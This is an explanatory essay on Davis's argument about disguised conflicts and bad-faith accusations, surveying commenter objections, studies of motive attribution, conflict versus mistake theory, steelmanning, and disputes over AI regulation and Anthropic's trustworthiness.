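Davis illustrates disguised conflict with an invented dispute between a factory owner who wants to expand onto neighbouring wetlands and a local environmental group that wants to stop the expansion. The commission deciding the case has a mandate to protect birds but not wetlands. The factory emits small amounts of a gas called Examplene, so the group argues that the latest research shows Examplene makes birds sad. The owner replies that still newer research shows it makes them happy, and that the earlier researchers mistook the birds' laughter for tears.

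Davis calls this a pseudo-disagreement, a conflict of interests that the parties argue as if it were a dispute about facts. Neither side cares much about Examplene's effect on birds. They can't both get their way over the wetlands, but Davis thinks it would be better to settle the matter without distorting what the public believes about the gas. He wants someone to be free to point out both sides' biases, because the public should take into account how each side chose its evidence.

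A commenter objected that the example seems perfectly designed to show why both sides should keep up the disguise. They are competing before a judge, not negotiating with each other, and the judge will decide the case on its effects on birds, so whichever side concedes the factual point will lose. The commenter compared Davis's complaint to saying that war would be more efficient if destroying factories did not weaken the enemy, which the two sides can't make true by agreeing to it.

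This is a good objection to expecting candour from the parties, but Davis's argument for exposing their biases doesn't depend on their candour. A journalist or a member of the commission could point out that each side found only the studies that suited it. Another commenter thought the commission should use its own resources to find out what is true and ask the parties to explain any departures from its findings. That would make the disguise less useful. The parties might also negotiate privately. For example, the owner might offer to protect a larger wetland elsewhere. But each side would have to think a deal was better than its chances before the commission, and neither would want its private admissions to reach the hearing.

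### When to leave, and whether to trust an answer

The commenter who criticised the Examplene case also thought that neither of Davis's replies to "Look over there, a distraction!" would stop the other person from trying another distraction. Anyone who feels obliged to consider everything an opponent says can be kept busy indefinitely. So it matters whether the distraction was a tactic, which the opponent will repeat for as long as it works, or an accident, after which they can probably be brought back to the subject.

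Someone answered that every strategy includes a way out of the conversation. A person sticking to the object level can say that the discussion is going in circles and leave, and a person assuming good faith can suggest continuing tomorrow, when the other might be less distractible. The critic replied that the difficulty was knowing when to leave, not what to say. Another participant agreed that Davis had not addressed this, but thought it might be better to say that something feels wrong than to settle on "bad faith" too early.

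Persistence alone is a poor guide to honesty, as the invented speakers from earlier show. If the product is unsafe and each rebuttal has a separate chance of success, a biased speaker will hold firm through three rebuttals about 6 percent of the time and a liar about 73 percent. Three refusals would then be strong evidence of lying. But if the product is safe, both speakers will always hold firm, so the listener can't use their refusals to judge their honesty. The listener can infer dishonesty from stubbornness only to the extent that they already know the speaker is wrong. A person's record is more useful, since someone who has changed their mind in past arguments is more likely to be worth another attempt at persuasion.

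An audience makes distractions harder to deal with. In one commenter's example, Alice raises an irrelevant point, Charlie finds it persuasive, and Bob explains why it doesn't matter. Charlie agrees, Alice raises another irrelevant point, and the process starts again. Each of Bob's explanations may succeed, but the discussion gets nowhere. Bob could describe the pattern without mentioning motives, for instance by saying that Alice's last four points were irrelevant. This would stay close to the object-level argument Davis favors, and Charlie could check whether it was true.

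Another worry is that people cannot prove their motives. A commenter asked how psychoanalysis could avoid getting out of hand when the accused can only state their intentions and hope to be believed, and noted that some people cannot easily explain their own reasoning. One participant, who is often accused of bad faith, usually acknowledges that the suspicion is reasonable and explains why it is wrong, or asks what would change the accuser's mind. Another said that pushing someone in various ways and seeing how they respond shows whether they are in bad faith. This kind of test works better when the suspected motive is specific, because "bad faith" alone predicts much less. For example, someone who changed the subject only to avoid being pinned down will probably avoid the question again when offered an easy way to answer it.

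### Is the object level just good faith under another name?

One commenter saw little practical difference between sticking to the object level and assuming good faith. In the commenter's version of the distraction example, Alice responds to Zack as if he were a text generator, while Bob responds as if Zack's intentions were entirely good. Both form a view of Zack's intentions, keep it to themselves, and can change tactics later. Another commenter read Davis's advice that most people should stick to the object level as practically an endorsement of assuming good faith.

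The strategies differ when an argument depends on something the listener cannot check. If Zack offers a proof, Alice can examine it without caring why he offered it. If he reports the result of an experiment he ran last week, she has to decide how far to trust him, and there is no neutral way to do that. Someone assuming good faith would give him the benefit of the doubt. Alice could follow Davis's advice to treat intentions as off-topic and not discuss the question aloud, but that wouldn't help her decide what to believe.

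Another defence of good faith treats conversation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. The commenter who proposed this defence counted honest engagement as cooperation and promoting one's own view by any means necessary as defection. On this account, a community should demand good faith, forgive occasional lapses and exclude persistent defectors. It should keep the norm even if hidden motives are common, because good faith becomes more common only if people try to practise it.

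Someone replied that this confuses acting in good faith with assuming that others do. The commenter answered that the two can't be separated, because a player who doesn't expect cooperation has no reason to offer it. That is too strong, since a player can cooperate in the first round as a policy, without expecting cooperation in return, and then respond to what the other player does. The model also makes honesty look more like a sacrifice than it often is. A person who honestly considers an opponent's evidence may learn something even if the opponent is only trying to win, and Davis's later distinction between exchanging favours and finding out the truth relies on this.

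The game is a better argument for forgiveness. Suppose two honest people exchange twenty messages, and each message has a 5 percent chance of seeming hostile by accident. If they take the first such message as a sign of bad faith and end the conversation, they have a 64 percent chance of ending it by mistake. If they wait for two in a row, the chance falls to about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a commenter's point that assuming good faith adds a limited amount of forgiveness to a game in which each side otherwise answers hostility with hostility.

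The same commenter thought the norm also protects people from their own hidden motives. Someone who has decided that an opponent is in bad faith can easily justify lying to them, shouting at them or manipulating them as a way to keep the conversation productive, when the real reason is a wish to punish them or to avoid backing down. This objection is awkward for Davis because it starts from his own premise that self-deception is common, which implies that it will also affect how people judge each other's motives. The commenter accepted that some people should assume less good faith than they do.

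### How well people judge each other's motives

Davis's case for naming specific motives depends partly on how good people are at guessing them. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, a paper in Psychological Science, reports experiments on how people judge characters in short fictional stories. In the first, 323 participants expected the characters to do whatever satisfied their worst motive, and to behave worse than the participants themselves would. A preregistered second experiment, with 967 participants, reproduced the finding about worst motives for the original stories but not for new ones. Participants again thought the characters more likely than themselves to do things they considered morally bad. This result is better supported, but it could arise partly because people judge themselves too favorably.

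Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked whether people in actual conflicts explain their own side's aggression by love for their group and the other side's by hatred. In their first study, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the opposing one on a seven-point scale. The love score averaged questions about empathy, compassion and kindness towards the party's own members. Participants rating their own party gave it 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate, while those rating the opposing party gave it 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate.

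The researchers then surveyed 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians about why each side supported attacks across the Gaza border. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes").

| Motive | Israelis about Israelis | Palestinians about Israelis | Palestinians about Palestinians | Israelis about Palestinians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of their own side | 3.10 | 2.77 | 3.34 | 2.23 |
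| Hatred of the other side | 2.30 | 3.45 | 3.29 | 3.27 |

Both groups thought love mattered more than hatred on their own side and hatred mattered more than love on the other, though Palestinians rated their own two motives almost equally. The largest gaps were in how Israelis rated Palestinian love, which was much lower than Palestinians rated it themselves, and how Palestinians rated Israeli hatred, which was much higher than Israelis reported. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred almost exactly as Palestinians did, so people can be roughly right about an opponent's hostility and still underestimate another motive that matters to the opponent at least as much.

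These comparisons do not prove that either side misjudged the other, because people's accounts of their own motives may be wrong. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to respond in a certain way, not an error. Davis has particular reason not to treat self-reports as the truth, since he thinks people often hide their motives even from themselves. The results are still a problem for anyone who expects to settle a dispute by naming the other side's motive, because the accused will often sincerely reject the description.

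A further study of 331 Democrats and Republicans suggests that people's first answers are not always their best. The researchers offered some participants money for accurate ratings of the opposing party. Participants without the offer rated their opponents 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love, while those with it gave 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love, reversing the usual pattern. The offer also made people somewhat more optimistic about a successful resolution, but had no clear effect on their willingness to negotiate. It may have made them think harder about their opponents, or give the answers they expected the researchers to mark as correct.

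Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the basic finding. They replicated it with 635 American partisans, with another 641, and again with 500 of the second group three months later. The difference between how people rated their own party and the other was at least as large as in the original American study. They did not preregister these studies or repeat the test with payments.

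Hughes and Stewart also measured how much people thought the other party threatened their own party's values, power and resources. People who perceived more threat judged the other party's motives more harshly, but not their own party's. Because Hughes and Stewart measured perceived threat rather than manipulating it, they cannot say whether it causes the harsher judgements or results from them. Either way, people who feel most threatened by their opponents are likely to attribute the most hostile motives to them, which is a good reason to follow Davis's advice and start with the object level.

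## Conflict theory, charity and disputes about AI companies

People who argue about politics may be wrong about the facts, or they may want different things. In *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander described two views about which matters more. Mistake theorists see politics as doctors debating how to cure a patient they all want to save. Conflict theorists see it as a war between groups with opposed interests, in which debate settles little. An employee can argue with the boss about a raise, but the result depends mostly on how much power each has. Each camp also applies its theory to the other, so mistake theorists think conflict theorists have misunderstood something, while conflict theorists think mistake theorists are on the enemy's side.

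Alexander took the distinction from a commenter and said his own account oversimplified it. He leaned towards mistake theory, but admitted he had been treating conflict theorists as if they had missed an elementary point. Within a month, Richard Ngo, who later worked on AI, published *In defence of conflict theory* (2018), which disputed Alexander's judgement that conflict theory was less helpful than mistake theory.

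A single dispute can involve both conflict and mistake. Alexander imagined conflict theorists complaining about a hired expert whose slides "prove" that taxing the rich a little would set off a volcano. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) pointed out that the people who believe the slides are mistaken, and that reason and debate could win them over. The same is true of Davis's factory case, where the public may end up with a false belief about the gas.

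Alexander returned to the subject after Donald Trump took office again in 2025. In *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* he argues against the view that political disagreements come from material interests. Someone who earns $1 million a year might save $50,000 from a tax cut. But if that person's own efforts raise the chance of the cut by Alexander's figure of only 0.000001 percent, those efforts are worth about a twentieth of a cent. He adds that a 2017 limit on a tax deduction caused little protest, though it cost many well-off Democrats about 5 percent of their salaries. Yet people fight bitterly over vaccines, he notes, though nobody in the general public gains by being wrong about them.

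Alexander thinks people support positions that make them feel good about themselves and their group, through half-conscious motivated reasoning that strong evidence can still overcome. Here he concedes a lot to Davis, because someone who doubts vaccines out of resentment towards experts is in bad faith in Davis's broad sense, even if the doubts are sincere. So Alexander rejects conflict theory but accepts that hidden motives are common. He and Davis disagree more about how to respond to those motives. Davis would leave the motive alone or name it, whereas Alexander suggests accommodating it, for example by praising the rich as job creators while asking them to pay more tax.

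### Davis on trusting authorities

In *Conflict Theory of Bounded Distrust*, another post from 2023, Davis criticised a different essay by Alexander, who had argued that news channels and scientific authorities bend the truth only in certain ways, and that savvy people learn those ways and can trust these sources about everything else. Davis thought this argument left out the purpose of the lying.

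His main example is a speeding driver who asks a police officer whether they could "take care of the ticket here". Corrupt and honest officers both recognise the bribe. A corrupt officer can accept it, but an honest one cannot prove in court that the driver offered it. The officers act differently because they want different things, not because one is savvier. Similarly, Davis thinks that when a government calls a tax rise a "revenue enhancement", opponents understand the phrase as well as supporters do. But people who want to organise a revolt need everyone to know that everyone else has noticed, and vague language makes this harder.

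One commenter objected that Davis was casting Alexander as a servant of the powerful, and the powerful as something like Stalin's government. The commenter pointed out that the Alexander passage Davis quoted, about a hostile environment full of lies, discussed a roughly Stalinist society, not the present-day United States. Alexander also had not said that officials or broadcasters were honest. A mistake theorist can believe that a government lies constantly and still reason politely with a neighbour who trusts it. The commenter also rejected Davis's closing claim that a regime's supporters see dissidents as mistaken while dissidents see supporters as enemies, because supporters of most regimes see dissidents as enemies too.

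These are good objections, and Davis partly accepted them. He maintained that the problem of distrust is the same whether authorities lie a lot or a little. But he worried that his political differences with Alexander had contaminated the post, and he said his intuition linking mistake theory with loyalty might be wrong.

He also restated the problem without the politics. An authority makes a claim, and a second person says that the authority wouldn't lie about this sort of thing. The listener must decide whether this person is a good judge or an accomplice. Suppose a good judge vouches for 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the person has a 30 percent chance of being an accomplice who would vouch for anything, the ratio drops to about 2.1. Two listeners who are equally good at spotting lies can therefore trust the same authority to different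 degrees if they disagree about who is working with it.

### Charity and stating an opponent's view

Mistake theorists often recommend the principle of charity, which means reading an opponent's words in their most reasonable sense. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises the principle in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He thinks "charity" confuses being friendly to people with having accurate beliefs about them. The most reasonable reading of what someone said may not be what they meant. And anyone whose view looks absurd under criticism can call the critic uncharitable without offering a better reading.

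Bensinger prefers the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed. To pass it, you must state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. Bensinger sees less use for steelmanning, answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even one the opponent did not give. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who found that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views.

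Davis took the opposite position in January 2024, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. He usually wants to learn about the world, not about other people's models of it. He could not pass an Ideological Turing Test (ITT) for Islam or extrasensory perception, and is content to reject both anyway. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on his views before they tell him he is wrong. But he thinks anyone who wants the truth has a selfish reason to repair a flawed objection, since the repaired version might expose a real error. Programmers routinely do this with each other's suggestions.

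He makes an exception for people he suspects of caring more about winning than about the truth. If someone keeps misrepresenting his view, he may ask them to repeat it in their own words. This is a better check than asking about their intentions, because a dishonest person can easily claim to mean well. It isn't a reliable test of motive, though, since an honest person may fail it by misunderstanding him.

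In a later review of this post, Davis wrote that people rarely volunteer arguments for the other side because "most disagreements are actually disguised conflicts". His review of *Assume Bad Faith* says only "a lot of", and the evidence for the stronger claim is thin. The debating experiment suggests that people who have prepared one side may have fewer arguments to offer the other, even if they are willing. One reader suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and the Ideological Turing Test for people, which seems sensible.

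### The launch of the Center for AI Policy

Davis's essay soon came up in a policy dispute. In August 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a group seeking regulation of advanced AI, announced its launch on LessWrong. Critics replied that the group might create a powerful, ill-informed bureaucracy influenced by the industry. They also said it was understating how many companies its rules would affect.

One commenter found these objections reasonable but doubted they were the critics' main reasons. As far as the commenter could tell, most of the critics did not think AI was likely to destroy humanity. The commenter quoted Davis's factory case and added that supporters of regulation had their own incentive to play down its costs. Even so, the commenter thought people were right to stay on the object level, and that psychoanalysing each other would make things worse.

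The comparison with the factory is only partly right. The owner and the environmental group want different things, whereas the Center and its critics could all want humanity to survive but disagree about how much danger it is in. Suppose a law costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The law is worth passing if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1 percent. Someone who puts it at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about every cost. The sceptic may sincerely object to the law's cost, but that cost would have to fall tenfold to change their mind.

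Another participant then described the conflict openly, apologising for sounding bitter. LessWrong had long included people who thought AI was a small or distant risk, or who simply enjoyed discussing how to reason. This participant felt that the campaigners for regulation had betrayed the site's intellectual standards by mentioning the side effects of their proposals mainly to dismiss them, using loaded terms such as "AI proliferation", and writing introductions to the subject meant to persuade beginners rather than inform them.

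This accusation was about motives, but it cited specific actions, so others could answer it. Someone much more worried about AI agreed with part of it, disputed the examples, and said they cared about saying what they believed, not about holding a coalition together. A third person pointed out that any problems with the proposed policy would remain whatever other reasons its critics had.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

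The thread under Mikhail Samin's post *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (November 2025) is a harder test of Davis's advice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and Samin argues that its leaders have misled people about this. The participants quoted here were not discussing Davis's essay.

Samin's best-documented charge concerns agreements that barred some departing employees from criticising Anthropic and from revealing that they had agreed to this. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the practice public in 2024. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then said the company would not enforce the agreements and regretted that some had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a lie. Neel Nanda confirmed that the agreement he had signed explicitly forbade him to mention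 it.

Another charge concerns the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and protecting increasingly capable models. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. According to Samin, it dropped this commitment in October 2024 without saying so, and later recorded the change under the wrong version.

Some other charges are more open to dispute. Samin says Anthropic tried to weaken or kill SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured mandatory testing. A commenter replied that Anthropic had wanted to replace a strong bill that couldn't succeed with a weaker one that could, and that the governor vetoed the bill anyway. Other claims rest on anonymous sources, and one reader said a report of private lobbying was impossible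 to evaluate without more context. Samin also withdrew a supposed quotation from an employee after learning that it was someone else's recollection.

Samin argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind would resemble a random walk, whereas they consistently move towards behaving like any other company. The underlying idea is sound, because people who can predict which way they will next change their minds should already have moved that way. Six independent changes, each equally likely to go in either direction, would all favour commercial interests less than 2 percent of the time. But the changes are not independent, since one discovery about the competition could cause several of them, and Samin chose which changes to list. The pattern also can't show whether the leaders were deceiving other people or themselves.

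#### Ngo's objections

Ngo, the early defender of conflict theory, agreed that Samin had collected evidence of "various shady things". But he thought "untrustworthy" was too vague a charge, because Samin had not specified whether the comparison was with other AI companies, companies in general, or some ideal. He also thought the post was mainly an attempt to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to understand the company. For example, Samin wrote that Anthropic was now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Ngo could not tell whether Samin knew anything about how the two companies divided their staff or computing power, or had only noticed that both sold products.

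Ngo's first objection is much like Davis's complaint about "bad faith". It applies better to the title than to the post, which makes many specific charges that Anthropic could answer one by one. Ngo's second objection is about motive. Samin did hope to reduce trust in Amodei and in Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, but he said so openly, so he was not acting in bad faith as Davis uses the term. His wish to lower trust is still a reason to check how he selected his evidence.

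Ngo disclosed that he was a friend of Habryka and of the founders of another company, all of whom Samin had criticised in earlier posts, and that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. The friendships might have made him harder on Samin. The shares gave him no obvious reason to defend OpenAI's rival, although they might have made him dislike attacks on AI companies in general.

Samin responded by applying Ngo's own words to him, to show that the criticism failed its own standard. Ngo replied that a post with a strong headline claim should meet a higher standard than a comment. Ngo had also speculated that Samin's Russian background might explain why he was ready to suspect people in power, while saying he didn't want people to focus on this. Samin called this an attack based on his origin and asked people to discuss the facts. Ngo's speculation was specific, as Davis recommends,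 but it didn't help readers check any of the charges against Anthropic.

#### Deception, bias and broken promises

A commenter tried to restate Samin's argument as a choice between two possibilities: either Anthropic's leaders had good reasons for everything that looked bad, or they had abandoned the mission and were persuading employees that they hadn't. Samin said this misrepresented him, so it failed the Ideological Turing Test, and the commenter relabelled it as the argument they would have made themselves. It was still a decent steelman, and someone else preferred it to the original post.

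The person who preferred it also thought coordinated deception was extremely unlikely, partly because Anthropic employed many people like those who had left OpenAI in protest. They thought it more likely that the leaders meant well but held biased beliefs, reported events selectively in ways that didn't feel like deception, or failed to notice what parts of a large organisation were doing. Samin said this was closer to his own view.

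For some purposes the difference hardly matters. Several people, including the investor Dustin Moskovitz, left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In a passage Samin quotes, Raymond Arnold of LessWrong lists explanations ranging from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to outright lying. Arnold thought it mattered less which of the worse explanations was true, because the question was how far to trust what Amodei said, not how good a person he was. Davis says something similar about bias and deception. But the difference still matters to employees, who can argue with the leaders.

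Other participants wanted to leave psychology out altogether. One said the post's strength was its reliance on facts, and disliked seeing the discussion turn to the inner lives of Anthropic's staff, Samin and Ngo. In this commenter's view, Anthropic had acted against its own statements, and readers could ask whether it would keep future commitments without knowing why it had done so. Another was frustrated that people on LessWrong kept presuming good faith where it was so easy to exploit, and thought nobody should take any company's statements at face value. The two positions are compatible, because readers can refuse to presume that a company is honest and still judge it entirely on its record.

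Even then, they may disagree about what the record means. In the dispute over the Center for AI Policy, for example, one participant suspected that the real disagreement was about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is large may reject compromises that seem sensible to someone who thinks it is small.

### Sacks, Amodei and "regulatory capture"

At the end of November 2026 Amodei published proposals for a US law on advanced AI. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next. They would also let the government block the training or release of a model. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took these proposals and similar appeals from other companies as a sign that AI developers don't trust themselves or each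 other. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage. The accusation is therefore both a claim about what the law would do and a suggestion about why Amodei wants it.

Sacks had made a claim about effects in October, when he criticised an earlier bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that its threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, would eventually cover many startups. This could be true whatever Anthropic intended. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $9 million in five years. Congress could raise the threshold over time to account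 for this.

The audits and evaluators Amodei proposed in November would probably burden a small company more than a large one, if the law covered both. But the waiting period he proposed would hold back companies that already have powerful models, including Anthropic.

Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation to protect their position and keep out new competitors. This suspicion is reasonable, and Alexander's tax example doesn't count against it, because a leading AI company could keep a large share of the benefit from a law that excluded its rivals. But an executive who was frightened of AI might also ask for regulation, so the request alone is weak evidence of either motive.

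Samin thinks Anthropic fought regulation to stay competitive, and Sacks's charge implies that it now seeks regulation for much the same reason. Both could be right about different laws, but we can predict very little from a motive that fits support and opposition equally well. Sacks could make his charge easier to test by predicting, for example, that Anthropic will resist any amendment exempting smaller companies. If Anthropic accepted the amendment, that would count against the charge, and the startups would be exempt whether or not the charge was true.
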